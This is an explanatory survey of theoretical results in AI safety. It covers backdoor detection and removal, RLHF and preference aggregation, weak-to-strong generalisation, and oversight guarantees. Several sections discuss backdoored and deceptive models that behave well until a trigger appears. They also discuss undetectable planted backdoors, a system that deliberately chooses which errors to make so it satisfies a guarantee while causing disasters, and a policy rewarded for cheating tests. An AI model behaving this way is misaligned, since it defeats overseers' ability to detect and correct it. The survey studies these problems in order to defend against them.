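Matolcsi's imagined model, which behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, resembles a model with a backdoor. In computer security, a backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on a special trigger input. For example, a dishonest supplier might sell a bank a loan model that approves any application containing a secret pattern. The model would pass the bank's tests because ordinary applications almost never contain the pattern.

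Alignment researchers use backdoors as a stand-in for deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model might also behave well until it sees signs that training is over. Backdoors are easier to study because a theorist can define the attacker, the trigger and the clean original model. A deceptive model's bad behaviour, however, would arise from the training data and the network's design rather than from an attacker, and the model may not closely resemble any well-behaved one.

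### What "undetectable" means

Four cryptographers and complexity theorists proved that the bank may have no feasible way to find a backdoor by inspecting the model before using it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the model's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can distinguish the two procedures' models noticeably better than by guessing.

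Their theorems cover two kinds of inspector:

- **Black-box.** The inspector can run the model but not look inside it. If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a dishonest version that such an inspector cannot detect. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ.
- **White-box.** The inspector has all the weights and the training data. Undetectable backdoors still exist for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. The proof for one assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as much of modern cryptography does. The proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

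The white-box result is more alarming but much narrower. It covers networks whose hidden layer stays random, whereas developers normally train every layer. Quanta Magazine (2023) noted the focus on relatively simple models, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The result also assumes that someone builds the backdoor deliberately, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors.

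Both theorems are about inspecting a model before the trigger arrives. A related problem is finding the inputs that would make a model misbehave, which AISI calls "eliciting bad contexts". A defender who waits until the trigger arrives also has the trigger itself to examine.

### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at ARC, 2024) frames the question of how much this helps as a game. Let F be a class of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

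1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, picks a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F such that

   f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), but P_{x∼D}[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

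The defender sees the full description of the suspect function and can draw random inputs from D, but the only labels available come from that function. If the attacker's f* breaks the rule in step 3, the defender cannot lose when the coin toss selects f*. The class F is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

Suppose, for example, that each function in F returns 1 on exactly one string of n bits, and that all inputs are equally likely. The attacker picks f, which returns 1 on some string s. The trigger x* is almost certainly a different string, so f(x*) = 0 and f* must be the one function in the class that returns 1 on x*. The defender can therefore report a backdoor whenever the function returns 1 on the given input. This fails only if the randomly drawn string is s, which for 20 bits happens about once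 in a million games.

The attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise the attacker could in effect remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, by choosing an f that marks x* and an f* that marks some other random string. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that marks one random string, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

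But the random trigger is also the main flaw in the analogy, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. A deceptive model would misbehave on whatever inputs happen to reveal that training is over, not on an input chosen at random.

### Defending by relearning

How well a defender with unlimited computing power can do depends on the *VC dimension* of F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. In the example it is 1, since no function there returns 1 on two different strings. If the VC dimension is d, the best possible confidence is

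max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. For d = 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in 100,000, the proof guarantees a confidence of at least 98.5%.

The defender relearns the function. In this example, the defender draws a sample of about 20,000 inputs labelled by the suspect function, uses it to predict the function's answer on the given input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. The backdoor affects so few inputs that at least four out of five samples will contain none of them, so those samples reflect only clean behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

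The number of examples needed for PAC learning also depends on the VC dimension, so without limits on computing, defence is about as hard as learning. But the general version of this method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time strategy can reach any confidence 1 − δ, provided that ε is smaller than 1 divided by some polynomial in n and 1/δ. They proved two main results:

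- Every class that is efficiently PAC learnable is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learner in the method above.
- The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, if one-way functions exist and so does *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles equivalent programs so that nobody can efficiently tell them apart. An efficient defender then does hardly better than a coin toss, even if the backdoor changes the answer to only one input out of 2ⁿ.

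Neither result carries over easily to deceptive alignment. Relearning is a doubtful remedy because learning produced the deceptive model and might do so again. The negative result assumes that the defender does not know how the attacker built the circuit, and a single secret from that process would make the trigger easy to spot. Developers, by contrast, have a complete record of how they trained a model. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested studying games in which the defender knows more about where the function came from. ARC's later plan to build explanations while a network trains also relies on this knowledge.

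### Is there a natural class in between?

The two results allow for classes that an efficient defender can protect but an efficient learner cannot learn. Christiano and colleagues found a contrived example, consisting of 2ⁿ random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker can never find an f* close enough to f, so the defender wins by trusting everything. The proof gives programs access to a shared random function, and Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom one would also work.

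Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k bits receives 1/2ᵏ of them. Suppose the clean tree reads a bits of the trigger and the backdoored tree reads b. The trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all those bits, which is at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a large a + b. A random trigger rarely lands on a deep leaf of the clean tree, so a is usually small and b has to be large. The defender therefore only needs to count the bits read. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves, a defender who rejects any input on which the tree reads 17 or more bits has a confidence of at least 99%, provided that the backdoor affects fewer than one input in ten billion.

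This defence takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples, so it is faster than any learner. This speed doesn't prove a gap exists, because Christiano and colleagues knew of no proof that small decision trees are hard to learn when all inputs are equally likely. The defence also assumes this uniform distribution, whereas efficient defendability requires a strategy that works for every distribution.

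They therefore asked for a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable, and called this a central challenge for later research. AISI included the same question in its list for complexity theorists. "Natural" has no definition, so theorists could disagree about whether an answer counts. The 2024 paper also names a candidate that AISI's wording omits: polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only as fast as log n. These are known to be hard to learn if computing discrete cube roots, a problem from cryptography, is hard. A proof that they are efficiently defendable would answer the question, and a proof that they are not would rule out the leading candidate.

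A short search in early December 2026 found no answer to either version. One difficulty is that a defence for such circuits probably has to examine how the function reaches its answer, as the decision-tree defence does, and an attacker can make the computation look ordinary. Thomas Read gave an example in which the clean formula returns 1 if the last two input bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also returns 1 on one extra input, which is all 1s except for a final 0. The obvious way to write it includes a part that becomes active only when the first n − 1 bits are all 1s, which would be easy to notice. Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A monitor that looks for unusual activity at individual gates would therefore miss the trigger, so the defender might have to rewrite the formula before checking it.

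### Backdoors that come from training data

Attackers in ARC's game can choose any function in the class, but training may not be able to produce all of them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If an efficient training procedure installs a trigger condition this way, the procedure is itself an efficient learner of that condition, so conditions that are too hard to learn cannot be installed this way. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and recover the condition.

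Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two trigger conditions that had the same form and both depended on a secret. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the condition was learnable, but neither did better than chance when it was hard to learn.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, since a defender with equivalent data can do whatever the attacker did. It is still relevant to deceptive alignment, where the bad behaviour would also come from training. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and for a deceptive model, nobody may have any until it has misbehaved.

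### Removing a backdoor without finding it

After proving that some backdoors are undetectable, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan looked for ways to make them harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

Their starting point is an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. The user can add x and y by picking a random number u and having the program compute (x + u) + (y − u). This takes three calls, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs were bad.

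The trick works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of bits. Learning a linear function of n measurements from scratch takes on the order of n examples. Their basic method corrects the answer to one question without any labelled examples, and the number of times it queries the suspect model does not grow with n. But to guarantee an error of at most δ in the corrected answer, the suspect model must already be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For 100 measurements, that limit is 2,000 times smaller than δ.

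They count a method as secure if its answers are essentially the same as those of a clean model chosen independently of the suspect one. This is a different game from ARC's:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task? | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input? | Chance | The attacker |
| What can the defender use? | The function's full description and examples labelled by it | Answers from the model and, in some cases, correctly labelled examples |
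| What is the aim? | To tell whether the answer has been tampered with | To give a good answer that the attacker cannot influence |

Removing a backdoor is therefore a different question from the one listed. It suits alignment better in one respect, because it doesn't involve a random trigger, but it requires the defender to know a good deal about the form of the correct answers. If those answers follow no pattern, Goldwasser and colleagues show that cleaning a model is no easier than training a new one. Nobody has identified a suitable pattern in the correct answers to a question like "is this research plan safe?"

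The new setting does contain a gap like the one ARC was looking for. A parity function computes whether the number of 1s in certain positions of its input is odd. Cryptographers believe that learning one from random examples is infeasible if some of the labels are wrong, but it is easy for someone who can choose the inputs. A defender who has a suspect model can choose the inputs to it, so cleaning the model can be feasible when learning from scratch is not. This doesn't answer the listed question, because PAC learning assumes correct labels, which make parity functions easy to learn.

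AISI also recommends a paper by Gluch and Goldwasser that now has a third author and a new title, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025). They study defenders who train their own models, so there is no planted backdoor. The attacker instead looks for inputs that fool the model without looking unusual. Such inputs also limit what input filters can catch. They prove that every learnable classification task has an attack that fools every defender with much less computing power than the attacker, a defence that withstands every attacker with much less than the defender, or both. "Much less" means below roughly the square root of the stronger side's computing power, so a side with 10¹² steps can beat opponents with fewer than about a million.

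The proof relies on each question having one right answer. Gluch and colleagues use cryptographic assumptions to construct a task with many acceptable answers. Every fixed model of limited size is vulnerable on this task, but a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input is not. Like ARC's game, this result gives the defender a reason to wait for the input, but it leaves open which classes are defendable against a planted trigger.

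## Guarantees for learning what people prefer

Goldwasser and colleagues can clean a suspect model only if they know what form its correct answers take. For most of what people ask a chatbot, nobody has written down the correct answers, so developers collect human judgments instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to give answers more like the ones people prefer. To prove or refute the claim that RLHF gives people what they want, theorists must first define it precisely.

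### From choices to a theorem

Most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for noisy choices. Suppose an answer y is worth u(y) to some person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The person prefers y to y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The number β measures how reliably people pick the answer with the higher value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suggest a β of about 4.6. At that level, a person picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. If two answers differ in value by 0.1, the same person picks the better one 61% of the time.

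Training has two steps. Developers first give each answer a reward r(y), chosen so that the formula, with r in place of βu, makes the observed choices as likely as possible. They then look for a policy π, meaning a probability for each answer, that maximises

E[r(y)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the model before this training, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(ηr(y)) and rescales the results. A larger η therefore lets the reward change the model more.

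A theorem about this procedure has to settle four questions:

- Do the choices come from one person, or from many people who value different things?
- How do choices relate to welfare?
- Which answers do people compare, and how many comparisons does each person make?
- Does success mean a high fitted reward, or a high average value to real people?

Theorists usually answer the question about welfare by making an assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies a common one, that people's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences. Most of the theorems below use this assumption, although AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists biases and limited attention among the reasons judgments can mislead.

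### How much data, and which answers it covers

Suppose one reward function explains everyone's choices. The number of comparisons needed then depends heavily on coverage, meaning whether people have compared the answers that matter. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives a standard measure for data drawn from the reference model:

C = the largest value of π\*(y)/π_ref(y) over all answers y,

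where π\* is the ideal policy. If π\* gives some answer half the time and the reference model gives it once in 2,000 tries, C is at least 1,000. A set of 10,000 sampled answers would then contain only about five examples of it.

A stricter condition requires the data to cover every candidate policy. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes a compromise in which the data need only cover policies close to the reference model, since the KL penalty rules out the rest.

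Recent theorems require less coverage and less data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses a method that acts on its current estimates without allowing for uncertainty. If the data cover the ideal policy, the method needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons to get within ε of the best achievable score. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many comparisons, not four times as many, as it would in an opinion poll. If developers collect comparisons during training, total regret after T rounds grows only as log T, so going from 1,000 rounds to a million doubles it. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already obtained logarithmic regret for a different algorithm, without any coverage assumption.

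The KL penalty explains much of this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an answer is at most e^η times as likely under the best policy as under the reference model, so C is at most e^η. This bound is about 7 for η = 2, but about 485 million for η = 20. The guarantee is therefore most useful to developers who change the model only a little. It also measures success by reward minus the penalty, and a high score on that measure helps people only if the reward reflects what they value.

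### What the same choices cannot reveal

Several reward functions may fit even unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which ones remain possible for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between sequences of actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general definition in which two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable if f(R₁) = f(R₂), where f(R) is the data that a reward function R would produce.

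Two reward functions can explain the same choices, which is harmless if the same behaviour is best under both. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every answer changes neither the choices nor the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) therefore calls a model of choice identifiable if unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

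The ambiguity is harmful when the people choosing cannot see what matters. Suppose reviewers see only whether a program passes its tests. If they assume that passing code is correct, their choices will be the same under a reward for correct code as under a reward for passing the tests. But the best policy for the second reward may be to cheat on the tests.

Disagreement creates another ambiguity, even when everyone can judge the answers perfectly well. Suppose 100 people ask for a cake recipe, and 15 of them are allergic to nuts. To those 15, a nut-free recipe is worth 1 and an almond recipe 0. The other 85 slightly prefer almonds, so the almond recipe is worth 0.1 to them and the nut-free one 0. The nut-free recipe has the higher average value, 0.15 against 0.085. With β = 4.6, however, the share of comparisons it wins is only

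0.15 × 0.99 + 0.85 × 0.387 ≈ 0.48.

The allergic people care ten times as much as the others, but their choice probabilities are only about four times as far from 50%. The almond recipe therefore gets the higher fitted reward, and without a KL penalty the trained model would always recommend it.

More comparisons of the same kind would not help. If all 100 people valued the almond recipe about 0.02 more than the other, it would win the same 52% of comparisons, and it would be the right one to recommend. Halpern and colleagues note that this problem arises in every model of choice where the probability of choosing an answer is not linear in the difference in value.

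Asking each person twice could distinguish the two populations. If both choices follow the formula independently, people in the group with allergies would repeat their first choice about 59% of the time, compared with 50% in the group that agrees. Halpern and colleagues describe theorems showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population.

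### How much welfare the method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the highest average value that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average value of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations. In the recipe example the ratio is 0.15/0.085, or about 1.8. They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

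(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

for every number of possible answers. For β = 4.6 this is about 2.34, so even the best method might achieve less than half of the possible average value.

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves this bound. It uses no reward and treats training as a game between two policies, each of which produces an answer for people to compare. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time.

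The proof is short. If two answers differ in value by d, the better one's chance of winning exceeds ½ by at least βℓd and at most βLd, where L = ¼ and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. The policy with the highest average value cannot beat the NLHF policy more than half the time. Averaging these bounds over people then gives

L × (average value of the NLHF policy) ≥ ℓ × (highest average value).

The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the expression above.

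RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most the square of the NLHF bound, or about 5.5 for β = 4.6, and for large β it is at least about twice the NLHF bound. With a KL limit it can grow exponentially in β. The reason is clear in an example with three answers and 100 people:

| Answer | Value to 96 people | Value to 4 people | Average value | Wins against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
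| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.192 | 4.4% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

Suppose the reference model almost never gives Z and the KL limit keeps Z rare, so training in effect chooses between X and Y. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons include Z. Y does slightly better against Z than X does, so RLHF gives Y the higher reward and chooses it, although X is worth almost five times as much on average. In direct comparisons, people would prefer X to Y 69% of the time, so NLHF chooses X.

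Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly as βB, where B bounds the logarithm of the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. B is about 7 for a thousandfold mismatch and about 14 for a millionfold one. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion.

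The exponential result is therefore mainly a warning about data collection, and it gives developers another reason to care about coverage. Many of the sample-complexity theorems already assume that the data come from the reference model, which may not be true when developers reuse old comparisons to train a newer model.

A model that has information about its users can do better still. In the recipe example, giving each group its favourite recipe would raise the average value to 0.235. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the NLHF guarantee to many overlapping groups at once, with one comparison per person. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group with 1% of users needs ten times as much data as one with 10%. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer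 that the KL limit permits, that group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. The developers have to choose the groups in advance, and the model has to be given each user's group memberships.

### The voting rule inside the reward

Social choice theory studies how voting rules combine conflicting preferences, often by testing them against axioms, which are properties that any reasonable rule should have. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer, the Bradley–Terry fit is a voting rule. It ranks answers by their *Borda score*, which is how often people prefer an answer to one drawn at random from the comparison data. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Answers with higher rewards have higher predicted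 win rates, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda score.

The Borda rule is sensitive to near-duplicates. For example, X may get a higher reward than Y when developers compare X, Y and Z equally often, but Y overtakes X if they use 100 slightly reworded copies of Z, because Y does better than X against each copy. Language models produce many such paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to answers with many similar ones, but it requires choosing how to measure the distance between answers. NLHF ignores exact copies, but even very slight rewording can change its result.

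Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers. Halpern and colleagues show that this leads to a different rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under this rule, X stays ahead of Y however many copies of Z there are, but the nut-free recipe still loses.

A more surprising failure arises when the reward must be a weighted sum of an answer's features. For a broad family of fitting methods that includes Bradley–Terry, Ge and colleagues (2024) proved that there are populations in which everyone prefers one answer to another but the fitted reward ranks them the other way round. The fit uses one set of weights for all comparisons, so it may get a unanimous pair wrong in order to match others better. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that suitably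 reweighting the comparisons prevents this failure.

These axioms are easier to check than welfare because they do not depend on how strongly people feel. For the same reason, satisfying them does not guarantee high average value. For example, the almond recipe wins a majority, so a rule that always follows majorities would choose it.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the work described so far, people could judge the answers. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the supervisor is weaker than the model. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, and GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the weaker model. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

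Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound on the improvement. Measuring every error as an average squared difference, they showed that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is how far the trained student still disagrees with its teacher's labels. Suppose four planks are each 5 metres long and the teacher measures them as 4, 6, 5 and 9. The teacher's error is (1 + 1 + 0 + 16)/4 = 4.5. The student knows that the planks are all the same length, so it looks for the single number closest to the labels, which is 6. The misfit is (4 + 0 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3.5, and the student's error is 1, exactly the difference.

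The theorem requires the student's possible functions to form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two is also possible. This holds if developers retrain only the model's last linear layer. The set must also contain the true function, and the student must find the function in the set that best fits the teacher. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for limited data, but halving its sampling error takes 16 times as many labels.

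The theorem guarantees nothing when the student can reproduce the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher measures every plank as 7 metres, the student fits the labels perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the error remains. This case should worry alignment researchers because a capable model can easily learn a consistent human bias. Charikar and colleagues also suggest choosing among weak teachers by subtracting the misfit from each teacher's error, but nobody can calculate that error on questions whose answers can't be checked.

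Later work relaxes the conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and replaces the convex set with mixtures of k models, which adds an error that vanishes as k grows. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and supply the hard ones from its own earlier training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple neural network and finds that a student with too little data may overfit to its teacher's labels. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can lose some of the gain if training continues too long.

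### Which questions came from alignment

Charikar and colleagues responded directly to an alignment question, since Burns and colleagues had used weak models to stand in for people supervising superhuman AI. Oko and colleagues also answered a published question, but it came from a paper's closing discussion, not from a list.

Most of the other ideas are older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the Borda result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Peter Fishburn developed the voting rule behind NLHF in 1984, and Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to compare voting rules. RLHF later prompted theorists to adapt these tools.

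UK AISI published its lists too late to have prompted the main results, and the lists cover the subject unevenly. They include no question for economists about combining the preferences of people who disagree, although distortion would have been a good topic for economists. A later list, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), treats preference training as a form of voting. For learning theorists, AISI names weak-to-strong generalisation as one of the methods that need more evidence, a year after Charikar and colleagues published their theorem on it.

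AISI's questions about hidden rewards go further than the existing theorems. Human values concern things like suffering and biodiversity, which a model cannot observe directly, so AISI assumes that the true reward R\* depends on a hidden state of the world. The model receives only observations and a few human labels. AISI asks when those data are enough to identify R\*, how many labels that takes, and whether a model that cannot learn R\* exactly could still find upper and lower bounds on it that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

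Skalse and colleagues provide a way to state the first question. The inequality behind the NLHF theorem is a modest example of such bounds. If two answers each win half of their comparisons and β is 4.6, neither can have more than 2.34 times the average value of the other. But the bound assumes that the people comparing the answers know what each is worth to them, so it cannot rule out a catastrophe they do not foresee.

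## Guarantees for oversight when some errors remain

A system trained on the right reward can still make mistakes, and theorems about oversight usually allow for some. The main theorem on prover-estimator debate, for example, guarantees correct answers on a 1 − ε share of questions, where ε is small. In its May 2025 agenda, UK AISI pointed out that learning theory normally treats the remaining failures as random, whereas a sufficiently advanced system might control which questions it gets wrong.

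Suppose a guarantee allows an error rate ε of 0.001, and a system makes a million decisions, ten of which could cause a disaster. The guarantee then allows 1,000 failures. If these fall at random, there is about a 1% chance that they include any of the ten. A system that chooses its failures can get all ten wrong and still meet the guarantee. Errors can also cluster in bad places without scheming, as with the mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss.

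### Online training and low stakes

Online training continues while a system is in use, so the system keeps learning from the inputs it actually meets. Buhl and colleagues rely on it in their safety case, using a bound that Paul Christiano described in 2021. Suppose that a single decision can lose at most ρ, that developers retrain the system after every k decisions, and that the training objective is perfect. Over T decisions, the system then falls short of an aligned one by at most a constant times

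ρk√T.

If ρ is £10 and k is 100, the bound is £1 million over a million decisions, or £1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 10p per decision. But if one decision could lose £1 billion, the bound for the first million decisions would be £100 trillion, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

This is an average-case bound, because it limits the total loss without ruling out any particular error. Buhl and colleagues therefore call a setting low-stakes only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. They argue that their sealed data centre qualifies, partly because regular resets limit how many actions the agent can coordinate. They also assume the agent is not extremely superhuman. For high-stakes settings such as medicine, AISI asks theorists whether a system could abstain, and whether developers could limit the damage from its failures or check its actions beforehand.

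### Asking for help

Most learning algorithms with regret guarantees try every option and see what works. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which this fails. One action earns a point every round, and the other leads to a trap, a state in which the agent earns nothing forever. If the agent does not know which action is which, no algorithm can do well in both cases.

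Kosoy lets the agent delegate a decision to an advisor, who acts in its place. The advisor never enters a trap and always has some minimum chance of taking the best action, but may otherwise choose poorly. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor's habits, one of which is true. It takes an action itself only if the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise it delegates, and what happens next helps it rule out hypotheses.

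Let H be roughly the number of rounds the agent plans ahead. Kosoy proved that regret relative to the best possible policy grows at most as H^(3/4), and the number of delegations at most as H^(1/4). Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million multiplies the bound on delegations by only ten. But the theorem requires a finite number of states and actions. Its regret bound also grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, and nobody could list the hypotheses for a system that deals with the outside world.

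A later model, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), does not use such a list. It defines the payoff μ_t(x, y) as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t if the agent takes action y on input x. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. Total regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's, and the aim is for it to approach zero as T grows. An average regret near zero would not be enough, since one catastrophe in a million rounds barely changes an average.

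The agent must be able to apply what it learns on one input to similar ones. If π(x) is the mentor's action on input x, the assumption is that

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot.

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose L is 1 and the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, with the range divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own correct action, so advice about one doesn't help in another. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess adds only 1 in 40,000 to the risk on average, but 450,000 wrong guesses cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000. The mentor always avoids catastrophe. In general, if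 the number of requests grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1.

The way out is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class can have a finite VC dimension, provided that the inputs are not too concentrated, or a finite Littlestone dimension, a similar measure for inputs that an adversary chooses. The agent then works as follows:

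1. It gives each policy in (an approximation of) the class a weight, and usually picks one at random according to the weights.
2. On a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weights of policies that disagree.
3. On the other rounds, it looks for a similar recorded input on which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If there is none, it asks.

The first two steps limit the number of mistakes, and the third limits how much risk each one adds. If the agent makes 1,000 mistakes and each adds at most a one-in-a-million risk, the total is at most 0.1%. Plaut and colleagues proved that both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent makes a request approach zero.

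They approach it very slowly when inputs are complicated. If one number describes each input, a million rounds require about 100,000 requests, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten numbers per input, a million rounds require about 720,000.

The 2024 paper ended with the open problem of whether such an agent could also earn a high reward where its actions permanently change its situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that it can, under similar assumptions. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows their own path, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps getting further behind the mentor. The proof relies on the agent never seeing its payoffs, which means the same safety bound holds whatever counts as a catastrophe. If the agent's total extra risk over a million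 rounds is at most 0.0001 under every definition of catastrophe, it loses at most about 100 points out of a possible million.

| Year | Paper | Safe option | Growth of regret | Growth of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Kosoy | An advisor who avoids traps | H^(3/4) | H^(1/4) |
| 2024 | Plaut and colleagues | A mentor | Shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| 2025 | Plaut and colleagues | A mentor | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
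| 2025 | Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn* | Doing nothing | T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus a cost for very unfamiliar inputs | No requests |

In the table, n is the number of dimensions of the input or state, and the rates leave out constants and logarithms.

AISI's list includes the problem of finding an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T even if there are traps and the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. The 2025 theorem is partial progress, because its agent needs no hypotheses about the environment. But the theorem still requires the mentor's policy to belong to the known class and the agent to measure perfectly how familiar a situation is. Plaut and colleagues call this kind of detection of unfamiliar situations a major open problem.

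Real mentors also make mistakes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) bounds the regret of a system that learns which expert answers to buy while still learning how to correct them.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut study an agent without a mentor. In each round, the agent can do nothing, which earns zero, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that similar inputs have similar rewards and that following the policy is worthwhile on the most familiar input.

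They proved that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if some inputs are unfamiliar enough. They also proved that if every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting is worthwhile.

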